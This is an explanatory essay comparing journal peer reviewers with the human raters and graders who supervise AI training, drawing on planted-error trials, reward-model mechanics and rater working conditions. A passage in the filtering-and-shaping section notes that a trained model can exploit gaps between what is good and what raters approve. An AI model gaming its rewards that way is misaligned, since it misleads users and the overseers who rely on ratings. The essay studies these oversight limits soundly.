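# How journal reviewers differ from the raters who supervise AI training

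## What journal reviewers and AI raters each do

In peer review, outside experts assess a research manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge an AI model's outputs, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more common. Both rely on people to notice mistakes, so people often cite findings about journal reviewers when arguing about AI. They point out that when researchers deliberately put errors into manuscripts, expert reviewers missed most of them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, cites a trial in which 522 reviewers found on average 2.6 of nine major errors. The argument is that people who rate AI outputs are unlikely to be more careful than scientists reading papers in their own field, so a model that learns from their approval must learn from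 many wrong verdicts and shouldn't be expected to be reliable.

Some AI researchers hold a version of that conclusion. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) call RLHF "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, make a narrower claim in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people make systematic errors. Spotting a bus in a photograph also lacks written criteria, but people do it well, and their answers make good training material. On this account, the problem is that people's errors are systematic, which a count of missed errors does not show.

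The journal evidence supports the pessimistic conclusion only if two further things are true. First, a rater's job must be similar enough to a reviewer's that we can expect a similar detection rate (the share of known errors that a judge reports). Second, a rate measured on finished texts must predict what happens in training, where the texts change in response to the verdicts. Both depend on how journal review and AI rating work.

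### One paper in peer review

*Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021), by *Nature*'s editor in chief, describes how the Nature journals handle a submitted paper. An in-house editor with research experience reads it first and asks how new the result is and whether the data and analyses support the conclusions, while support staff check ethics and conflicts of interest. If the evidence looks too weak, the paper goes no further. Otherwise the editor sends it to two or three outside researchers, or more if it spans several disciplines, chosen so that together they cover the methods as well as the conclusions. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* sets a similar norm of at least two independent experts.

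Each reviewer reads the manuscript in confidence and writes a report on what is wrong, unclear or missing, usually with a recommendation. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a set of rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), tells reviewers to keep to the agreed deadline, declare relationships that might bias them, and get the journal's permission before using AI to help with a review. Editors must give reviewers everything that may be relevant to the evaluation, including supplements. Journals' requirements for access to the underlying data vary. Some editors ask an independent biostatistician to analyze a trial's data, but many reviewers never see the data and so can't find errors that are visible only there.

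The reports then go to the editor, who decides. A journal does not have to follow its reviewers' recommendations, whether for or against publication, according to ICMJE, and an editor may turn down a sound paper because it does not suit the journal. The editor can also ask for a revision, which BioMed Central's *Making a decision* advises when a paper would probably be acceptable after some changes. The authors then receive the comments of both reviewers and editor. The revised version goes back to the reviewers, who may raise new questions. Skipper writes that a paper published in a Nature journal has typically been through several such rounds. An editor can still reject an accepted paper before publication if doubts arise about its integrity.

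A reviewer's report is written advice that another expert weighs against other advice. When one reviewer misses an error, a second reviewer, the editor, a statistician or a reader of the published paper may still catch it. An experiment that scores reviewers one at a time measures how reliable each reviewer is. The journal as a whole may be more reliable, but not by much if all the reviewers overlook the same things.

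### One prompt in feedback-based training

Engineers call the model in training the *policy*, because they treat it as a source of outputs with certain probabilities. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. One answer builds *n* separate lists. A shorter answer builds a single list and repeats a reference to it *n* times, so a change to any of the lists appears in all of them. The two results look identical when printed. A hypothetical policy might give the correct answer seven times in ten and the faulty one three times in ten, and training consists of changing those probabilities.

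The model being trained first produces several answers to the same prompt. A rater, who is paid to judge them, then scores or ranks them. In the OpenAI study, the outputs were written critiques of code, and raters marked each from 1 to 7 on several qualities. They saw four critiques at a time because people's marks are more consistent within one comparison than across separate occasions. When the same workers reviewed code themselves, they could run it, consult reference manuals and decline a task.

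Raters cannot keep up with a training run, which needs a score for every output the policy tries. Engineers therefore use the ratings to train a second model, the *reward model*, which predicts what a rater would have said. In the most common design it assigns each answer a number *s*, and the gap between two numbers predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

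When the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. When A scores one point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time. Engineers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' actual choices.

The *reward* is the number that the training algorithm receives for an output, such as 2.1 for the function with separate lists and 1.1 for the one with the shared list. The policy generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. ChatGPT learned from its contractors' ratings this way, as *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025) explains for a general audience. The cycle can then start again, with raters judging the altered policy's answers. McAleese and colleagues collected ratings across many versions of their models over several months.

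Raters can make two kinds of error. A rater who runs the shared-list function once, sees *n* empty lists and approves it has produced a *false positive*, a wrong output that the grader accepts. ("Grader" means whatever does the scoring, whether a person, a reward model or a program.) A rater who marks down the correct function because its notation looks odd has produced a *false negative*, a correct output that the grader rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) define each as a rate in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. The false positive rate is the probability that an incorrect response earns the reward, and the false negative rate is the probability that a correct one does not.

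A reviewer who finds only three of a paper's nine errors may still correctly reject it, so finding 30 percent of errors does not mean accepting 70 percent of bad papers. Likewise, a rater who compares two answers can prefer the better one without finding the exact fault in the other. The false positive rate (the share of bad work accepted) can be inferred from the detection rate only where an output contains a single decisive error and the verdict depends on noticing it.

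### What raters do in 2026

Some AI raters still do the work in its original form. *I Work in Hollywood*, a first-person account, describes a job that involved reading a conversation between a user and a chatbot, checking it against a rule book that dictated how the chatbot should respond, scoring the response from 1 to 5 and writing a justification. Many of the users were asking whether their feelings were justified or somebody's behavior was acceptable. Nieman Lab found in 2025 that workers on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, label data, draft test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of outputs.

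As models improved, companies began to look for specialists, since judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms that recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. One of them, Mercor, pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At least some raters therefore have relevant knowledge, contrary to the usual picture of them as anonymous clickers, though a credential doesn't prove that its holder catches errors.

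Much of this specialist work involves *rubrics*, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. A rubric for a legal brief might include naming the right statute, addressing the other side's best argument, and citing only cases that exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade tasks such as briefs and financial memos. At the data company Surge, according to Sacra's *Human Rubrics Boost RL 13%*, people instead write the rubrics, and an automatic grader uses them to score the model's outputs during training.

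In that arrangement, a person writes a rubric in advance that defines what counts as good, and an AI judge (a language model instructed to grade) applies it to every output. The judge can misapply a good rubric, but the rubric can also be bad. If its author forgot to ask whether the cited cases exist, a legal brief full of invented cases loses no marks for them, however many times the judge grades it. Journal review has no close equivalent to this second failure, because a reviewer who notices a problem the journal's form doesn't cover can still describe it in the report.

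In mathematics and programming, programs now do much of the grading. Gupta and Joshi describe how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automated check. An answer checker compares the final answer with a key. A test suite runs the program that the policy wrote and checks the results. Lean, a proof checker, confirms that each step of a formal proof follows. None of these needs a person to rate outputs. Most open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, now rely on this method. Developers are extending it to medicine, science and open-ended writing, but the grader there is usually an AI judge with a rubric, so the rubric brings human judgment back into the grading.

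Even the strictest programs depend on something that a person or another model wrote beforehand. A checker that matches text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". A test that only looks for *n* empty lists will pass the shared-list function, as the hasty rater did. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. The reference material can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, contain errors.

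When AI is trained on arithmetic with known answers or code with thorough tests, people choose the problems and a machine grades the answers, so how often a tired expert catches errors in a manuscript has little bearing on the result. It matters much more in training for advice, tone, essays, legal and financial documents, and research that ends in a prose argument, because the reward there still comes from what a person approved, either directly or through a reward model or a rubric.

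### Filtering and shaping

A journal reviewer judges work that already exists. Suppose a journal receives 100 submissions, 40 of them with a serious flaw, and its reviewers recognize only a third of the flawed ones but never reject a sound paper. They stop 13 flawed papers and miss 27, so the journal publishes 87 papers, of which 31 percent are flawed instead of 40 percent. Even this weak filter leaves readers better off than no filter, and the flaws it misses don't lead to more flawed papers being written.

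Training uses a rater's verdict to change the model that produced the answer. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in group relative policy optimization, an algorithm common in training with automatic graders. Suppose the model produces eight answers to a prompt, and the grader gives two of them a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the two approved answers about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6. It then makes the answers with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the grader approved one of the two answers by mistake, that answer gets the same +1.7 as the correct one.

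Journal reviewers also shape what gets written, since their comments change papers during revision and experienced authors write with reviewers in mind. But that influence passes through authors who know their subject and have reasons besides publication to get it right, and it acts over a few rounds per paper. Feedback-based training repeatedly adjusts the model to increase its reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) points out that a model can therefore exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. When a rater prefers the shared-list function, the model becomes more likely to give that answer in the next batch, while a reviewer who overlooks a mistake lets one flawed paper into print.

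## Experiments that planted errors in manuscripts

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary submission contains, so nobody can calculate what share its reviewers found. Researchers who plant errors in a manuscript, however, have a list to check each reviewer's report against. McAleese and colleagues later used the same method with bugs in code.

### Three trials at medical journals

For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fake paper about a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine, and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all 262 reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review. On average, the reviewers reported about a third of the major errors. The average was 39 percent among the 117 who recommended rejection, 30 percent among the 67 who asked for a revision, and 17 percent among the 15 who recommended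 acceptance. Of all the reviewers who responded, 68 percent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They took a real paper that the journal had accepted but not yet printed, introduced eight weaknesses in its method, analysis and interpretation (Martyn 2011, *Peer review*), and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Reviewers mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Smith, then the journal's editor, reported in a *BMJ* editorial (1997, *Peer review*) that nobody found more than five and 16 percent found none.

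If every reviewer had the same independent one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, about 10 percent would have found none, instead of 16 percent. Some reviewers must therefore have read less carefully than others, or written down less of what they saw.

The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. It also tested whether reviewers behave differently when they know they are in a study. Four groups knew, and the fifth received the paper the way the journal normally sends one. Godlee and colleagues found no significant differences in performance between the groups. When the journal told reviewers what it had done, a few wrote angry letters.

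The largest of the three trials tested whether training improves peer review. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited about 600 *BMJ* reviewers and sent them three papers, several months apart. Each was a published report of a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers had three weeks and the journal's usual guidance. They were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors reported in each review, and their counts agreed closely.

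Four years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analyzed the errors in more detail. Reviewers had found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites the first of these figures. The small rise is weak evidence that reviewers improve with practice, because the papers differed, two of the three groups had received training before the later papers, and the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

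*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper. It would have been at most 1.4 if every reviewer had been equally likely to find any given error, so this trial too suggests that reviewers differed a good deal.

The reviewers did not rush, taking a little under two hours per review on average, although individual times varied widely, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 meta-analysis. Schroter and colleagues note that taking part in an experiment could have lowered reviewers' effort, because no real publication was at stake, or raised it, because someone was watching. A few reviewers searched the literature and found the original articles. Some of these assumed that the paper must be good, while others realized that somebody had tampered with it and looked harder. None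 of this seems likely to explain the low numbers, since the unsuspecting group in the earlier *BMJ* trial did no better.

The three trials used different papers and different lists of errors, and their reviewers caught, on average, between a quarter and a third of the major errors.

### Which errors reviewers find

Reviewers were much better at catching some errors than others. Biased randomization was the error they reported most often in all three papers in the training trial. If doctors can influence which patients get the new treatment, the healthier ones may end up in one group, and the comparison no longer shows what the treatment did. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed out this error, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not recommend rejection. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were worst at catching errors about a study's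 context.

Two thirds of the reviewers failed to notice that the migraine paper's conclusions did not follow from its results. This was arguably the paper's most consequential flaw, since a busy doctor would remember the conclusions. A reviewer needs no special statistical knowledge to compare them with the results.

Reviewers also miss omissions. Moher and Altman (2015), in *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, cite a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in real randomized trials. Nobody had planted those deficiencies, so the use of artificial papers probably doesn't fully explain the low detection rates in the experiments.

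Whether reviewers detect an error can also depend on the paper's result. In an experiment by Emerson and colleagues, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes, 210 reviewers received one of two versions of the same paper. One version reported that the treatment worked and the other reported no difference, but they were otherwise identical, including the mistakes. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it for publication. Perhaps they read less carefully when they saw a welcome result, or perhaps a disappointing one made them look for an explanation.

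The Emerson experiment shows that reviewers' misses are partly predictable, whereas an average of two errors found in eight could come from reviewers who miss things at random. This matters for the comparison with AI training because predictable misses are *systematic errors*, mistakes that depend on some feature of the work other than its correctness. An author could make errors harder to find by reporting a more pleasing result.

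Famous names can have a similar effect on the verdict. HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016) describes a fabricated paper with five subtle errors, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to accept it. In the earlier *BMJ* trial, reviewers who could see the names were instead more likely to recommend rejection, although the result was only just statistically significant. The effect may depend on whose names they are. Knowing the names made no significant difference to how many errors reviewers found in the *BMJ* trial, so a change in their verdicts need not reflect a change in what they noticed.

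### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues gave one group of reviewers a full day of workshops on what editors want and how to appraise a trial. A second group received similar materials by mail, and a third got nothing. Of the workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81 percent expected their reviews to improve.

| Group | Major errors found in paper 2 (of 9) | Recommended rejecting paper 2 | Major errors found in paper 3 (of 9) |
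|---|---|---|---|
| Mailed package | 3.14 | 92% | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 84% | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 76% | 2.71 |

At first, reviewers who had either kind of training found about one more error in nine than those who had none. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well reviewers did at the start. Trained reviewers did not take noticeably longer to write their reviews. The meta-analysis pooled this trial with three others, which tested training, mentoring or feedback from editors, and found no overall effect on the quality of reports, though the results varied widely between trials.

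The mailed training package improved reviewers' recommendations more than their detection of errors. Schroter and colleagues considered the papers so poor that rejection was the most appropriate recommendation. On the second paper, reviewers without training found 24 percent of the major errors, and 24 percent of these reviewers failed to recommend rejection. Reviewers who received the package found 35 percent of the errors, and only 8 percent failed to recommend rejection. On the third paper, 91 percent of those who had received the package recommended rejection, compared with 74 percent of those without training.

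A day is also very little training. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier observational research, which found that reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. But it leaves open whether a short course fails because reviewing can't be taught or because a day is too short.

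### Errors noticed and errors reported

In *The peer review drugs don't work* (2015), Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, argued that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. His evidence included a study in which reviewers had found a median of two out of eight planted errors. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had unknowingly been one of those reviewers, and she wrote to *Times Higher Education* to explain what she had done. Her report had called the paper unpublishable and listed three fatal flaws. She had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked. She was sure that many other reviewers had also dismissed the paper in a quick paragraph and gone back to their jobs.

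If she is right, the detection rate measures how much reviewers chose to write down. Schroter and colleagues had acknowledged the same possibility in their trial, where some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

Smith replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence about the other reviewers and that the *BMJ* had run similar studies more than once. Neither point answers her objection. She was guessing about the other reviewers, but it is also a guess that they wrote down everything they noticed. And if the method undercounts what reviewers notice, repeating the study doesn't correct that.

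The published numbers are a better test of whether early stopping explains the low scores. The study is identifiable as the 1998 *BMJ* trial because it had eight errors and no reviewer found more than five. If Greenhalgh's three flaws were all on the researchers' list, her shortened report was above the median of two, and reviewers like her would have raised the average. Early stopping could explain that median only if many reviewers stopped after one or two errors. It can't easily explain the 16 percent who reported none, unless they condemned the paper for flaws already in the original, which the researchers did not count.

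At both journals, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. They had no reason to stop early on the grounds that the paper was beyond saving, and those who wanted a revision had a reason to be thorough, because the authors would need to know what to fix. Some may also have stopped after the main points, trusting that a revision would deal with the rest. But a reviewer who had noticed most of nine major errors would probably not have asked for a revision.

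The rejecting reviewers may also have noticed errors they didn't report. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so this group would have reported more than the others even if its members had left out half of what they noticed. The migraine trial gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that reviewers noticed. Suppose that all 117 rejecting reviewers noticed all ten major errors, and that the other 82 noticed only what they reported, which was 27 percent on average. Reviewers as a whole would then have noticed 70 percent of the major errors, compared with the 34 percent they reported. The true figure is probably much closer to 34, since 70 percent would require every rejecting reviewer to have noticed every major error and, on average, to have left six of them out of the review.

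Greenhalgh's argument is stronger when applied to verdicts. An editor who receives a report identifying three fatal flaws does not need to know about the other five. On the first paper of the training trial, 70 percent of the reviewers who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58 percent of those who dropped out. So although the reviewers missed 71 percent of the major errors, only about a third gave the wrong recommendation. A reader who commented on Smith's article counted roughly 1,000 recommendations to reject the three papers and 300 not to, including those from trained reviewers, so 23 percent of the verdicts were wrong overall.

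A wrong verdict from every third or fourth reviewer is still poor for papers this bad. Schroter and colleagues say that *BMJ* reviewers don't usually see anything like them. A reviewer with an independent 29 percent chance of spotting each of a paper's nine major errors would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time, but would find the error in a paper with only one 29 percent of the time. The rejection figures therefore overstate how well reviewers would handle an otherwise good paper with a single serious flaw.

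Many AI outputs, such as the function with the shared list, are more like that good paper. They contain few errors, so it matters less if a rater stops early.

### False alarms

All three trials scored reviewers on the planted errors they found, with no penalty for false objections, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would have received full marks. The researchers also sent everyone a flawed manuscript and never a sound one, so the trials didn't measure how often reviewers reject good work. It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers who used the mailed training package became better at recognizing bad papers or harsher about all papers. They did find an extra error, so they probably didn't only become harsher.

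For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, covering the physical, biological and health sciences, and split each review into individual criticisms. They also had three AI models review the original manuscripts. 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms, each working on papers in their own subfield. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and if it mattered at least a little, whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

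The top-rated human reviewers were correct in 92.3 percent of their criticisms, and the lowest-rated in 79.1 percent. Human reviews contained nearly nine criticisms on average, so a review of that length would include fewer than one mistaken criticism from a top-rated reviewer and almost two from a lowest-rated one. But a criticism can be correct without being significant or well supported. Only 48 percent of the top-rated reviewers' criticisms were all three, as were 36 percent of the lowest-rated reviewers'.

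The experts who did the grading were not perfectly reliable either. Two of them independently graded the criticisms of 27 papers and agreed about correctness 86 percent of the time. But they called most criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another measure, which is less sensitive to such lopsided data and gives 0.82. If the two experts were equally strict, then when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about a third of the time. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be points on which competent scientists disagree.

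These results should be combined with those of the planted-error trials cautiously, because the *BMJ* trials are more than twenty years old and used very bad papers, while the newer study looked at papers that selective journals went on to publish. Still, the findings are compatible. Reviewers leave out most of what is wrong with a paper, but most of what they say is right. A rater with the same habits would let many bad outputs through but seldom mark down a good one for a fault it didn't have.

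The second half of that inference is weaker, because a correct criticism can still lead to a bad verdict. Almost every paper has some real weakness, and a reviewer can describe it accurately and then give it too much weight. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Planted-error trials avoid this problem by using papers that clearly deserve rejection. Most submissions are less clear-cut, and verdicts on them vary much more than the accuracy of the individual criticisms would suggest.

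### How much a second reviewer adds

The 2026 study also lets us estimate how often reviewers detect problems in real papers, without planted errors. Ecologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. If one reviewer's criticisms are a fair sample of a paper's problems, the share that a second reviewer also raises estimates the second reviewer's detection rate. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer also raised 25.8 percent of the first reviewer's criticisms, which is very close to the detection rates in the planted-error trials.

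The estimate could be too high because both reviewers are likely to mention obvious problems, which makes reviewers look better at finding hidden ones than they are. It could also be too low because editors deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, and some of the first reviewer's criticisms are trivial or wrong, so the second was right to leave them out. An AI model, checked against a small set of pairs that people had labeled, decided which criticisms matched. With those reservations, the low detection rate doesn't seem to be limited to the *BMJ* or to papers with planted errors.

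Low overlap also has an advantage, since reviewers who notice different problems catch more of them as a group. If three reviewers each had an independent 26 percent chance of raising a given problem, at least one of them would raise it 59 percent of the time. Real reviewers are not fully independent, but a journal that consults several should still catch considerably more problems than one reviewer would.

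The AI reviewers in the study, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, repeated one another's criticisms more often than human reviewers did. When Kim and colleagues paired individual criticisms from two different reviewers, the two criticisms made the same point about 21 percent of the time if both reviewers were AIs and 3 percent if both were human. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which limited each model to five criticisms and so encouraged it to pick the most prominent problems. But if AI reviewers also tend to overlook the same things, a second or third one will catch fewer of the remaining errors than another person would.

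## Surveys and records of time, pay, volume and stakes

A journal reviewer may have three weeks to return a report on one paper, while a rater may have five minutes for an answer and hundreds more to rate that week. Some of the differences in their working conditions are reasons to expect the rater to miss more, but others favor the rater.

Most evidence about these conditions comes from surveys, job advertisements and interviews, none of which measures accuracy. A reviewer can spend six hours on a paper and miss its main flaw, and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour can approve a bad brief. But working conditions affect how closely people can read and what they gain or lose by doing so. Knowing these conditions can therefore help us judge whether a detection rate from journals is likely to be too high or too low as an estimate for raters.

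### Hours per paper and minutes per answer

Researchers usually say that a review takes them between four and seven hours. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) cites three surveys, with typical times of 8.5 hours in 2008, 6 in 2009 and 5 in 2016. The paper's calculations use 6 hours, partly because people tend to overestimate how long they work. *Scientific sinkhole* (LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 300 researchers gave a median of four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. *The political economy of academic publishing* (Puehringer, Rath and Griesebner, 2021) reports a median of six hours among Austrian social scientists, with answers ranging from one hour to 50.

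Reviewers in the *BMJ* training trial spent less than half the shortest typical time in these surveys. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that those without training averaged 109 minutes. Medical trial reports are fairly short, and some reviewers may have stopped early because the papers were so bad. The survey figures may also be too high. LeBlanc and colleagues recruited through social media, and a questionnaire about the cost of peer review probably attracts people who spend a lot of time reviewing.

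If ordinary reviewers spend twice as long, the planted-error trials may understate how many errors they catch. But time is not the only factor. Schroter and colleagues found that training helped reviewers notice more errors, at least for a while, without changing how long they took.

The most detailed figures for raters come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by a union at Google's parent company and an advocacy group. Of those surveyed, 69 percent had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. A fact-checker on Google projects had five minutes per task, all day. A former worker on the Outlier platform described five-minute projects in which a task could involve reading, grading and commenting on an essay. Some raters of Google's earlier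 chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity campaign for better conditions and found their respondents through social media and worker networks, so they probably heard more from unhappy workers. Their sample also included people who moderate content or rate search results. Their survey is good evidence that very short time limits exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are in AI training.

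Specialist raters can get much more time per task. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for an article in The Verge and *New York* magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half, which is still close to the median time for a journal review.

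A model's answer is also much shorter than a paper, so time per thousand words is a fairer comparison. The lengths in this table are assumed round numbers, because the surveys recorded only times.

| Task | Time | Assumed length | Minutes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal review, low survey figure | 4 hours | 6,000 words | 40 |
| Journal review, middling survey figure | 6 hours | 6,000 words | 60 |
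| *BMJ* training trial, no training | 109 minutes | 3,000 words | 36 |
| Rater scoring one short answer | 5 minutes | 250 words | 20 |
| Rater comparing two short answers | 5 minutes | 500 words | 10 |
| Rater grading an essay | 5 minutes | 1,500 words | 3 |
| Rater comparing two longer answers, one-hour limit | 60 minutes | 1,000 words | 60 |

Most adults need about four minutes to read a thousand words, so five minutes is enough for a rater to read a short answer several times but not to finish an essay. The range of time among raters is wider than the gap between a typical reviewer and a rater of short answers. OpenAI's code contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per piece, near the top of that range, while an experiment by Wen and colleagues set limits of 3 and 10 minutes, nearer the bottom.

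Time per word overstates how much time raters have to check facts, because looking up whether a court case exists takes as long for a short answer as for a long paper. If an answer makes five factual claims, a five-minute limit leaves one minute for each, including reading time. But some errors are easier to see in a short text. To spot the migraine paper's unsupported conclusions, a reviewer had to compare separate parts of the manuscript. In a 250-word answer, the evidence and the conclusion would fit on one screen.

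Reviewers probably overstate the time they spend, while raters have a reason to understate theirs, because slow workers risk losing the project. A television writer whom Dzieza interviewed read his instructions with the time-tracking software switched off, and when he went over the limit he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. The company's records would therefore show less time than the task took. The true gap in time between the two jobs is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows.

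Raters working under short time limits should still catch fewer errors in long or technical outputs. The evidence is mostly workers' own testimony, though they have also changed their behavior. More than 60 percent of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked about this had escalated or skipped tasks because the time was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. This may do no harm if someone with more time rates the skipped tasks, but if nobody does, the model gets less feedback on the outputs that are hardest to check. For short answers that need no outside research, the time figures give little reason to expect raters to do worse than journal reviewers.

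### What reviewers and raters earn

Journals seldom pay their reviewers. Of the researchers who told LeBlanc and colleagues about compensation, 87.5 percent had never received any, and the rest had mostly received discounts on publishing fees or access to journals. Aczel and colleagues mention some exceptions, such as medical journals that pay statisticians and finance journals that pay for quick reports. Most reviewers do have a salary, which the university pays regardless of how careful their reviews are, and many review papers during working hours. LeBlanc and colleagues valued a reviewer's time on a typical first review at $179.

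About 90 percent of the Austrian researchers told Puehringer and colleagues that financial incentives were unimportant in their decision to review. Around 85 percent said interest in the topic and contributing to the quality of science were important. These answers may reflect how people prefer to think of themselves, so it helps that two journals have tried paying reviewers.

The journal *Critical Care Medicine* offered $250 per review to about half of 715 invited reviewers. According to CSPaper's *Would You Review More Papers for $250?*, 52.7 percent of those offered payment agreed to review, compared with 47.8 percent of the others. With about 360 people in each group, chance could easily produce that gap, and NeuroDojo's *A test of pay for peer review* (2025) treats it as no difference. The share of invited reviewers who completed a review was 49.8 percent with the offer and 42.2 percent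 without it, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Paid reviews arrived about a day earlier.

Editors scored 205 of the 333 reports and rated the paid and unpaid ones about equally, according to *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (2025). But these scores are only a rough guide to how well reviewers detect errors. *Effect of incentives on peer review completion* (Maslove and Cotton, 2025) describes a scale on which a reviewer can earn a top score by, among other things, catching something important that others missed. An editor who doesn't know that a paper contains an error can't mark a reviewer down for overlooking it, so the editors might not have noticed if payment made reviewers slightly more or less observant.

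*Biology Open* reported a much larger effect. It paid reviewers £220 per manuscript, but only if the review was on time and the handling editor considered it good enough. For papers submitted in 2025, the mean time to a first decision was 5.5 working days under this scheme and 37.7 under ordinary review, according to Journal Metrics (2026). Reviewers accepted 67 percent of invitations, compared with 23 percent. Since the payment came with a deadline, it is hard to say whether the money or the deadline sped up the decisions. An earlier pilot at the journal had cut the time from 38 days to 4.6. Slashdot's *Publishers Trial Paying Peer Reviewers* summarizes the results at both journals as faster reviews without a loss of quality.

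Paying reviewers can make them faster and more willing to review, and it does not seem to make their reports worse. Neither journal planted errors to test whether paid reviewers catch more of them. These results count against the idea that raters must be careless because they work for money, but they don't show that higher pay would make raters more careful.

Raters' pay varies widely. The median in the union's survey was $15 an hour. Fraizer (2025) reports in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that generalist raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, started at $16. "Super raters", who usually had a master's or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. By late 2026, companies were advertising much higher rates for specialists. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks advertisements on the platforms' job boards, counted 3,988 open roles with a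 stated hourly rate on December 4.

| Field | Highest median rate on a platform | Lowest median rate on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Among roles open to US residents in a broader category that combines law, medicine and finance, the medians ranged from $24 to $300. The platforms hire in different countries and may want different things from people with the same job title, so the higher-paying ones don't necessarily get better judgment. But an outsider who knows only that a lawyer rated an answer can't tell whether the advertised pay was closer to $20 or $141 an hour.

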